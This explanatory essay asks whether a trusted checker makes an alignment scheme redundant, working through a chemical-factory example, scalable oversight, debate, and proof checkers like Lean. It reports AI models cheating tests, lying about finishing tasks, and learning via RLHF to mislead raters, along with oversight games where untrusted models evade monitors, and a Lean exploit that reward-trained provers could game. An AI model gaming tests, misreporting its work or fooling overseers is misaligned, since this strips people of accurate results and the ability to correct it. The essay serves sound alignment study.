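# When a safe component makes the rest of an alignment scheme redundant

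## Alignment schemes built from several parts

An alignment scheme is a proposal for getting useful work from a capable AI system without the system acting against its users' intentions. In many schemes, one component, usually the most capable, does the task. Others assist it, criticise it, answer questions about it or veto its proposals, and the scheme's safety depends on at least one of them behaving well. A recurring objection, the redundancy argument, holds that a component good enough to keep the scheme safe could replace the whole scheme. To judge this objection, we need to know why people add the extra components and what they must trust those components to do.

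The word "alignment" has a broad and a narrow use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a narrower definition, which he calls intent alignment, in which the AI is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition covers a system's motive but not its skill, and people who depend on the result have to worry about both. A system can sincerely try to help and still get the answer wrong, or be very good at its work while pursuing something else.

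Suppose a company asks an AI system to design a chemical factory. The design runs to millions of pages of drawings, control software and operating rules, more than anyone at the company could read and understand in the time available. The owners want to know whether the factory is safe before building it, so they ask a second AI system, the checker, which answers yes. They must then decide how much to trust that answer.

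### Where human feedback runs out

The owners might first consider training the designer properly, so that they need no checker. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the system's outputs. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the main system over many attempts until its outputs score well with the reward model.

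Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an output's correctness, a hurried human rater's judgment of its correctness, and the score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimizes only the score. It improves correctness only to the extent that the reward model matches the raters' judgments and those judgments are accurate, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists both conditions among RLHF's strong assumptions.

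The raters' judgments roughly follow the truth for a recipe or a short letter, but not for the factory. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, used a simple graph to describe the problem. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks it can do rises, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) suggested thinking about hard tasks rather than agents smarter than people, since the two go together. This framing suits the factory, because the owners would be in much the same position if a team of brilliant human engineers had given them the drawings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out a further difficulty, which is that an AI agent may act faster than anyone can review its work.

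Hiring more raters would not obviously help, because if they all make the same mistake, averaging their judgements won't remove it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) singles out hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people get it right without being able to say how. Checking a mathematical proof is crisp, meaning that it has clear criteria of success. The factory raises both crisp and fuzzy questions. Whether a given pipe can hold a given pressure has a definite answer, but deciding whether the whole plant is safe enough takes judgement about which accidents are worth worrying about.

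Training a system on approval corrects the mistakes its raters notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. This can happen even if the system has no bad intentions. Bowkis and colleagues also collect signs of misleading work from models released earlier in 2026. On coding tasks with no possible solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the worry is about harder work, where they could not.

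How strongly ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead is less settled than people often assume. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge answers about a long story, or ten to judge a computer program. After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward model never received the story, and the model in training received so little of it that in roughly 86–88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. When they reran one of the experiments with a newer model and the full text, but without human raters, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward gaming disappeared.

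The three critics also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that products trained on user feedback have already misled people. The size of that incentive in a well-run pipeline is unknown. One of their control runs bears more directly on the factory. It used the newer model but still cut the story short, and the gaming did not appear, but accuracy was barely above chance. Training against a scorer that could not see the relevant facts produced a model that did not learn them.

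### Adding parts

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate alone. An overseer is whatever evaluates another system's behaviour, and may be a person, an AI system or a combination of the two.

Leike's example is a large language model that writes an entire code base. A human reviewer will miss subtle bugs in it. If another model identifies a faulty line and an input that will make it fail, the reviewer only has to confirm the bug, which is far easier than finding it. The same holds for the factory. Designing it is very hard and finding a fatal flaw in the design is hard, but once somebody has pointed to a particular valve and explained how it jams, an ordinary engineer may be able to confirm the flaw.

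This works well as long as the assistant keeps finding flaws. When it reports none, the owners have nothing to confirm. They must decide whether the design is sound, the assistant missed a flaw, or it noticed one and did not report it. Leike himself raises the general problem that, as tasks get harder, the assistant has to do work that people cannot evaluate directly, and it becomes hard to know when to trust it.

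Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes) uses researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy for this position. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants sincerely want to help, some only want to please the child in the short run, and some are after the money. All of them interview well. One hope is that the child can have the candidates criticise each other, and then need only verify simple facts. Karnofsky acknowledges that an argument between two adults might become too complicated for an eight-year-old to follow.

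Early measurements of how assistance affects human overseers are mixed. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that resemble oversight work, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Panels of three people scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. The scores were close partly because the researchers kept only datasets that models found difficult. The people and the model often erred on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

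The researchers then gave people help from a model. In one arrangement, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and suggested answers to most of them. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%. But on the questions that Gemini had got wrong when working alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, it fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. The comparison is observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop. The drop should still concern a factory owner, because the human is there to catch the model's mistakes, and average accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer of them.

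### Trusted parts, and the difference between doing and checking

"Trust" needs a precise definition here, and computer security has one. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* uses the US National Security Agency's definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an agency employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

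In an alignment scheme, the trusted part is the component whose good behaviour the scheme relies on without checking. A part can be trusted in this sense without being trustworthy. The untrusted part is the capable component that does the main work and may be mistaken or misaligned. In the factory example, the designer is untrusted and the checker is trusted, because if the checker wrongly answers yes, nothing else stops the owners from building a dangerous plant. If the owners used a third system to check the checker, that system would become the trusted part, at least for any failure that only it could catch. The chain of checkers has to end somewhere, and for now, as Shi and colleagues put it, oversight "bottoms out in human judgement".

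Three quantities help in working out how much ability the trusted part needs. The first, *g*, is the level of ability needed to carry out the target task, here designing the factory. The second, *v*, is the level needed to tell reliably whether somebody has done the task acceptably. The third, *c*, is the limit of trust, the highest level of ability at which people can build a system and still have good reason to trust it. Treating ability as a single scale is a simplification, since a system may be good at chemistry and poor at noticing fraud, but it is enough to state the problem. Plain human feedback works while the raters' own ability is at least *v*. The owners looked for a checker because their own ability is below *v*.

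Hopes for scalable oversight depend largely on *v* being lower than *g*. Leike thinks this holds very widely. Spectators who could never play professional tennis can see who is winning, and a shopper can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. He grants that there are exceptions. For example, signing your own name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. It is not obvious whether the factory is also an exception. A safe factory has no fatal flaw anywhere, so reliably confirming that a design is safe requires searching all of it. Confirming one flaw that somebody else has found takes much less ability than *v*.

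### Verdicts that train and verdicts that block

The owners can use the checker in two ways. During training, the designer produces thousands of practice designs, the checker scores each one, and developers adjust the designer towards whatever scored well. In operation, the designer is no longer adjusted, and the owners build a factory only if the checker approves its design. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives an example of oversight during training, in which debate between AI systems helps a weaker judge assign rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a protocol for overseeing systems already in use.

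A checker's mistakes can do more damage in training than in operation. If the checker overlooks a type of valve failure in operation, one bad design may get through. If it overlooks the same failure during training, the designer gets rewarded for every practice design that contains it, and may carry the fault into all its later work. However, checking designs in operation doesn't change the designer, so a misaligned designer remains misaligned after the checker rejects its design. If the owners keep asking for new versions until one passes, they are selecting for designs that get past the checker, as training can, but more slowly.

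Verdicts used for training can also take longer than verdicts used to block actions, which must arrive before the action. Developers can spend a week and consult many experts on each training verdict, provided they don't need too many verdicts.

Using one checker for both jobs weakens it, because a pass is poorer evidence once the designer has learned to satisfy that checker. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky similarly warns that audits could end up training AI systems to deceive their human auditors, though he adds that an AI auditor resembling the audited system might be harder to fool. In practice, the operating side is further along. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that developers are running AI agents under control techniques, which aim to work even if the model tries to subvert them. The paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using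 scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

### Five schemes and what each one trusts

Most of the schemes that attract the redundancy argument belong to one of five families:

- Amplification makes a more capable overseer by letting a person, or a model of one, delegate subquestions about the factory to many assistants, and it trusts that person or model to divide the question and combine the answers well.
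- Debate has two capable AI systems argue for and against the claim that the factory is safe, and it trusts the judge who decides between them.
- Eliciting latent knowledge starts from a model that can predict what the factory will do, adds a reporter to answer questions about what that model knows, and trusts the reporter to answer honestly.
- Tool AI restricts the system to giving advice, leaves every action to people, and trusts the adviser not to lead them into building something dangerous.
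- A guardrail estimates the harm of each action that another system proposes, blocks any action above a set threshold, and is itself the part that people must trust to get the estimate right.

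## The argument that one trusted part is enough

Each of these five schemes requires one part to do something difficult, such as dividing a hard question well or working out which of two debaters is right. Critics wonder what else a part that good could do. If the factory owners had a checker that could reliably tell from millions of pages of plans whether the plant was safe, perhaps they should have had it design the plant.

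Written out in steps, the redundancy argument goes like this:

1. An untrusted part does the main work, and the scheme is safe only if a trusted part reliably accepts good results and rejects bad ones.
2. To do this, the trusted part needs an ability of at least *v*.
3. A system able enough to judge the results reliably is also able enough to produce them.
4. People have good reason to trust the trusted part at that level of ability.
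5. They therefore already have a trusted system that can do the main work, and the untrusted part adds only risk.

Some trusted parts do a job other than judging, such as dividing up questions. The same steps apply to them if *v* stands for the ability that job requires.

Supporters of a scheme already accept steps 1, 2 and 4. Giving up step 4 would not help them, because a scheme is not safe if nobody has reason to trust its trusted part. They could instead dispute step 3, which is a claim about the task, since many tasks look like exceptions to it. Step 5 also relies on the unstated assumption that if people can trust a system to judge designs, they can trust it to make them.

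### Three forms of the objection

People who raise this objection rarely lay out its steps, and they mean different things by it. Some would use only the trusted part (the component form). Others would build the whole system with whatever made that part trustworthy (the method form). Still others object that nobody can build the trusted part without first solving alignment (the circular form).

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an example of the component form in 2022. He had compared plans in which one AI oversees another to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. He thought such plans were brittle because people use the overseer to catch problems they can't see themselves, so if it fails they won't notice and can't recover. Some readers replied that engineers often build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Wentworth allowed that an AI overseer might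 work if people also had excellent interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside a model. But he thought that with tools that good, the plan would do about as well without the overseer, because "the interpretability is where all the robustness comes from". He also thought the overseer might do harm by making the system more complicated.

Even if Wentworth is right, an AI still has to design the factory, since interpretability tools don't design anything. He would drop only a second layer of oversight, on the grounds that the first is good enough. Whether he is right depends on how much work the tools leave for people. If a tool printed one plain page listing everything the designer was trying to achieve, the owners could read it and would need no further oversight. If it printed ten million pages of annotated circuits, they would need help reading them, and the obvious helper is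 another AI.

The method form of the argument appeared in a reply to a proposal on an internet forum. In that proposal, two models watch an AI agent. One is rewarded for catching the agent behaving badly and the other for defending it, and a judge decides when they disagree. The commenter argued that anyone who could train a judge with the right values could train the agent the same way and discard the rest of the scheme. The proposal's author answered that the judge would be a human for all but the earliest training, and that the extra models were there so the human would rarely have to rule.

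That is a good answer when the judge is human, because nobody can give an AI agent the upbringing that made a particular person trustworthy. It doesn't cover early training, when the judge is an AI model trained on labelled examples. For that stage, the author would have to explain why the same training would fail on the agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the same objection in 2018 to a more developed scheme, Christiano's amplification plan. The plan needed AI systems that imitate people thinking through small questions. Yudkowsky expected a faithful imitator to be a very powerful AI, since it would need all the abilities of the person it copied. He listed what he would have to believe before the plan interested him, and one option was that there was a way to trust a single AI that powerful to imitate faithfully. He asked of that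 option "why can't we just use this scheme to align a powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in the first place.

One possible reply is that developers can check an imitator by comparing what it predicts a person will write with what the person then writes. They have no such record for a factory that nobody has designed yet. A method that relies on this comparison could make an imitator trustworthy without helping to make a designer trustworthy. Whether the method form of the argument succeeds therefore depends on the method, and a critic has to show in each case that the method would carry over to a designer.

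Yudkowsky ended the same critique with an example of the circular form. He thought his objections together implied that amplification cannot produce a powerful aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". Christiano accepted many of the difficulties but not that conclusion.

An older name for the circular form is "Friendly AI-complete". LessWrong's *Fai-Complete*, a wiki entry last updated in 2013, uses the term for any problem whose solution is equivalent to creating Friendly AI, roughly a superintelligence that shares human values. The entry applies it to AI systems that only answer questions or act as tools, and to Ben Goertzel's proposed "nanny AI", a moderately superhuman system meant only to hold off more advanced ones until people understand them better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a nanny AI could require solving every problem that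 building a Friendly AI would.

If they are right, the nanny is no shortcut, but it isn't redundant. LessWrong's entry adds that none of this makes a Friendly AI that acts freely any easier to build. When two projects are equally hard, there may still be reason to start with the one whose mistakes are easier to undo. The circular form of the argument, if it succeeds, shows that a scheme cannot get started, while in the component and method forms the trusted part is assumed to exist and the question is why anyone would build more.

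### When the extra parts add something

All three forms depend on how much ability the trusted part needs (*v*, as before) and how much it can have before people lose their reasons for trusting it (*c*). The ability needed to design the factory is still *g*.

If *c* is below *v*, any checker that people can trust will miss bad designs, and the scheme fails. If *c* is at least *v* but below *g*, the owners can trust a checker to judge designs that no trusted system could have produced, so the untrusted designer is useful. If *c* reaches *g*, a trusted system can design the factory by itself and the scheme is redundant.

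Suppose that designing the factory takes an ability of 10. The outcome then depends on how hard the design is to check:

| Limit of trust | Checking is easier (*g* = 10, *v* = 6) | Checking is as hard as designing (*g* = 10, *v* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 5 | The scheme fails | The scheme fails |
| *c* = 7 | The parts add something | The scheme fails |
| *c* = 10 | The scheme is redundant | The scheme is redundant |

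When *v* is 10, the redundancy argument is correct. Raising *c* from 5 to 7 gains the owners nothing, and once *c* is high enough for the scheme to work, they no longer need it. When *v* is 6, the scheme works and the trusted part could not replace it for values of *c* from 6 up to 10. The argument depends on the scheme always being either ineffective or unnecessary, which is true only when there is no such range.

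The middle band also shows how much the extra parts add. A trusted system alone can safely do any task whose *g* is at most *c*, while an untrusted worker with a trusted checker can do any task whose *v* is at most *c*, as long as the worker is capable enough. At *c* = 7, the owners can get a factory of difficulty 10, whereas a trusted system alone could build one of at most difficulty 7.

In these terms, someone who uses the circular form believes that *c* will stay below *v* until alignment is solved and will no longer matter afterward. Someone who uses the method form believes that whatever raises *c* to *v* will also raise it to *g*. The component form works only if *c* has already reached *g*.

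Philosophers call a similar problem the homunculus regress. If we explain sight by supposing a little man in the head who watches a screen, we have to explain how the little man sees. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Daniel Dennett quotes his answer from 1978. A theorist may divide a mind into little men, provided that each of them divides in turn into "less clever homunculi", until the last ones only have to pick the larger of two numbers and a machine can replace them. The decomposition explains something only if the parts are simpler than the whole. An alignment scheme has to meet much the same condition, because relying on a trusted part doesn't make the problem easier if that part is as hard to build and trust as the whole system. Dennett still thought his answer was basically right, but he had come to regret describing the parts as a committee. He thought that neurons compete with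 each other for energy and influence, so even a very simple part could have its own goals.

### Is checking easier than doing?

People who work on scalable oversight are betting that the middle band exists. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that an oversight mechanism must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it is assessing.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds sudoku to Leike's examples of easy checking, because finding the solution takes a long time and confirming it is trivial. His other example is a site like Instagram, which might take a team of engineers years to code, while anyone can quickly check whether it works. But how easy the site is to check depends on what the checker is looking for. It is easy to see that the site loads and shows photographs. Making sure that it does nothing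 else, such as copying private messages to a stranger, has a much higher *v*, and this is the kind of checking the factory owners have to do.

Checking can be harder than doing in cases besides Leike's signature example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, since one line that prints a word will do, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. People who find it obvious that checking is easier may be thinking mostly of problems like sudoku, which are famous for being easy to check.

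Christiano replies to examples like this that someone who asks for a program that stops doesn't need to be able to judge every program. They can reject any program they find unclear and ask for a plainer one. The same policy would help the factory owners. If the checker rejects every design it can't follow, it only needs to be able to recognise a clearly safe design. But it will also reject some good designs, perhaps including all the cheap ones.

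Wentworth worries that a designer that wants to get a flaw past the checker will search for designs that only look clear. He argues that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that if missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either. He had also looked at some entries from a contest for deceptively written code and thought a layperson could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. This did not reassure Wentworth, because a trick that people could not recognise would not show up as a counterexample.

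In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of the difference between his views and Christiano's comes from whether solutions are generally easy to verify. He takes Christiano to believe that they are. If Wentworth came to believe this too, he would expect delegation to work in some deep and general sense, and most of his other views about AI would move towards Christiano's.

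Experiments with language models give some support to both of them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. Human annotators marked each step of the models' solutions as right or wrong, and each model then checked its own work. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems, and the reverse was true on only a few problems. However, if 70% of a model's steps are right, it can score 70% as a checker by approving everything. A higher score shows that the model did better than that, but not that it could be relied on to find the one wrong step that invalidates a solution.

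In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes checking hard. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and had the same models judge each other's answers. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. On some hard problems, a strong checker was hardly more useful than a weak one. The general link between solving and checking fits step 3 of the redundancy argument fairly well, since it suggests that doing and checking draw on much the same ability.

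In the same experiments, mistakes by strong models were harder to catch than mistakes by weak ones. When OpenAI's GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Google models, one three times the size of the other, the gap in accuracy between them shrank by about 76%, largely because the smaller model's errors were easier to spot. So *v* is not a fixed property of the task, which matters when comparing it with *g*. Suppose the owners have a trusted checker with an ability of 7, and *v* is 6. They replace their designer with a better one whose remaining mistakes are subtler, and *v* rises to 8. The scheme now fails, even though the checker is the same and the factory is no harder to design.

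A better designer usually makes fewer mistakes, but this only helps when the mistakes are unintentional, as they were in these experiments. A designer that plants flaws on purpose can get better at hiding them without planting fewer.

José Pascual Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, goes further and claims that the middle band is empty. He divides the possible overseers of self-modifying systems into weak and strong. A weak overseer checks how the system behaves on a limited set of inputs, so the system can always be changed to misbehave on a single input outside that set without changing the overseer's verdict. An overseer strong enough to represent everything the system might do must also be a general, self-modifying system. No algorithm can determine in advance whether such an overseer will still work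 properly after it next modifies itself, and putting another overseer above it only moves the problem up a level. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that debate and amplification are each a point on a spectrum that "has no safe interior".

The mathematical results concern guarantees that cover every possible case, while *c* requires only good reason for trust. Nobody can prove that a human engineer will stay honest for life, yet people often have good reason to trust one. The proof about weak overseers shows that an undetectable harmful change exists, but not how likely a system is to make it. Gumbau Mezquita says that the results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

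The case against strong overseers also has less to do with *g* than it may appear. The proof requires them to be Turing-complete, which means able to run any program given enough time and memory. A 1980s home computer would qualify if its memory were unlimited, yet it could not have designed a chemical factory. So the proof does not show that an overseer must be able to do the task it oversees. It does give the owners good reason not to expect a permanent certificate for their designer. They still have the easier job of judging a finished set of drawings, which will not change after they check it.

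### What a single scale leaves out

So far ability has been a single number. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, began in the same way but found that they needed more than one. They had language models play games in which a trusted "Guard" tries to stop an untrusted "Houdini" from getting away with something. They measured each model's general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

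1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A Guard with the same rating as Houdini has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. The theory assumes that Houdini has more general ability than the Guard. If it doesn't, which is the case where *c* reaches *g*, oversight is unnecessary according to the paper, because people already trust the stronger system.

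Two models with the same general ability were not equally good at both roles, so each model also needed separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. As models became more capable, judges in a debate game improved, while the debaters' success at misleading them stayed about level. In a game about hiding malicious code, added ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because stronger attackers wrote working code more often, and less because they hid it better. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, using intermediate overseers where these helped. They got 51.7% for debate, where guessing would score 50%, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The models were following instructions to deceive, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. Even so, the results suggest that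 the ability needed to catch a stronger system depends a good deal on the kind of work, and that *v* marks a rising chance of success more than a sharp threshold.

Because skills differ in kind, a checker and a designer can have the same overall ability and still be bad at each other's jobs. A good fire inspector may know many ways a plant can burn down but not know how to make it profitable. Rating the inspector 10 on a general scale of ability would wrongly suggest that the owners no longer need a designer.

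A scheme that looks redundant on the scale can still be worth using if it lowers costs or saves time. Suppose the owners employ a team of engineers they trust completely. The team could design the factory in twenty years, or check somebody else's design in six months. Here *c* has reached *g*, so under the component form, the owners should get rid of the untrusted AI designer. Doing so would delay the factory by nineteen years. A delay that long could defeat the purpose of a safety scheme if less careful competitors did not wait, and Christiano has said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom such a scheme. The forum proposal with the human judge was meant to save the judge's time in this way.

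A capable checker also needs the right information. An AI designer may have run thousands of simulations of the reactor and learned that one mixture of chemicals becomes unstable on hot days. A checker of equal ability that sees only the drawings may have no way of finding this out in time. If the owners replaced the designer with the checker, as the component form recommends, they would lose what the designer knew. But the missing information also hurts the scheme, because a cleverer checker still wouldn't know about the hot days. Someone has to get that knowledge out of the designer or run the simulations again.

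Finally, people can have good reason to trust a system for one use and not for another. The owners could test a checker by planting flaws in half of a few hundred old designs and counting how many it finds. They have no comparable test for a designer, because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare a new factory with. It is also easier to hide something in a design that runs to millions of pages than in a one-word verdict. So the limit of trust might be 7 for checking and only 4 for designing. With *v* at 6, the scheme can still work. The method form fails, because the planted-flaw test that justifies trusting the checker can't justify trusting a designer.

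The owners would have to use the checker only in the way they had tested it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that an oversight process can confirm a true statement while steering how the overseer interprets the evidence or makes later judgements. Evidence that the checker's yes-or-no verdicts were reliable would not justify trusting a forty-page explanation of them. A high score on planted flaws shows only that the checker can find the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant.

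## Proof checkers: a case where the trusted part cannot do the job alone

The factory owners can trust their checker only as far as they have tested it. Mathematicians have a better reason to trust theirs, because it is simple enough to read. It is part of a proof assistant, a program for writing proofs in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. In 2005, Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant called Rocq to formalise the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps that was originally proved using computer calculation. His version ran to about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI systems now write proofs hundreds of times longer, and the same kind of checker can still check them.

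### How a small kernel checks a large proof

In Lean, another proof assistant, someone first states the theorem in a formal language. A prover, which may be a person or an AI system, then writes a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows, by one of a fixed list of rules, from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. If any inference fails this check, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

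For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the prover has to find a whole number that gives the sum when doubled, since a number is even if it is twice some whole number. If the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, that number is *m* + *n*, because 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). Once the prover has supplied *m* + *n*, the kernel confirms that this equation is an instance of a known law of arithmetic.

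Proving a hard theorem requires many such choices, including which intermediate results to aim for. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, working largely alone. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

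Nobody has to trust Claude to believe the result. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who started an earlier project to formalise the same theorem, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible filler because they have no reputation to lose. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) thinks such filler hardly matters in formal proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again (*Prediction*).

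Human referees are in a weaker position than the kernel. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow writes that he assumes a new proof is wrong until it convinces him. But he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and had to trust their authors and other readers. He also recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. The kernel also checks every step without any grasp of why the proof works, and that is enough to establish that the proof is valid. This is why the ability needed to check a formal proof (*v*) is so far below the ability needed to find one (*g*).

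All three forms of the redundancy argument fail here. The kernel cannot replace the prover, because nothing in it chooses what to prove next. Experts trust the kernel because they can read all its code and compare it with independently written versions, and nobody can make a large language model trustworthy that way. Building a kernel also didn't require solving alignment first, since people built kernels decades before there were capable AI systems to align.

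However, users can enlarge the trusted part without noticing. Some proofs contain calculations that would take the kernel too long. A Lean feature called native_decide runs the calculation as a compiled program and adds the result as an axiom, so the proof also depends on the compiler. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used this feature to get Lean to accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The company had found a function that, for one strange input, should return an empty piece of text but returned the full text when compiled. The two answers contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

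The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's standard command for listing a proof's axioms revealed the extra one. Lean's developers finished the repair within five days. Trail of Bits still wants more work on alternative kernels and on lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean. A human mathematician would gain little from submitting a trick like this, but training that rewards an AI prover whenever Lean accepts its proof would reward the trick as much as a real proof. People who use such provers should therefore check the list of axioms every time.

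### Proofs about software

The same arrangement works for software, where the theorem might be that a program never crashes. Until recently, verifying software this way cost too much for most purposes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

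Researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem report that Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). The proofs, which Rocq checked, come to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) puts this at around 600,000 lines for each compiled program of about 18,000 machine instructions. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

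The comparison is not quite like for like, because the seL4 team proved that their code does what a detailed specification requires, while Claude proved something narrower about each library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. Within those limits, a program will exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Even so, a few years ago no one would have considered doing this for 123 libraries, and it required no extra trust in the system that wrote the proofs.

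### Certificates, and the cost of finding them

In principle, a kernel could find proofs by itself. A programmer could add a few lines of code that generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and pass each one to the kernel. If a theorem has a proof, this search will eventually reach it. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> strings of length 1,000, and Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem has 13 million lines. Step 3 of the redundancy argument is that a system able to judge results can also produce them. For formal proofs, this is true only if time doesn't matter.

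Complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, describes this using two classes of yes-or-no problems. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Whether a theorem has a formal proof below a given length is a question in NP, and the proof is the certificate.

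The best-known example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. Anyone who has such a setting can check it by going down the list, but finding one by brute force could mean trying 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations if there are 1,000 variables.

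The producer has to supply the certificate, because a checker that receives only the word "yes" has to solve the problem itself. Certifying a "no" is much harder, because nobody knows of a short certificate for every list of conditions that *cannot* all be met. The claim that a factory is safe resembles a "no", since it means that no combination of faults leads to an explosion. A proof would save the owners from searching through all those combinations, but it might be very long. Theorists have also studied checkers that question one or more powerful provers instead of reading a fixed certificate, an idea behind AI debate.

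Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two main reasons for the belief. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for problems like 3-SAT, and such a method would make every problem in NP easy. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P and NP were equal, people could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. If the method were also fast in practice, a simple search program attached to a kernel could replace the untrusted prover, and the redundancy argument would hold for proofs.

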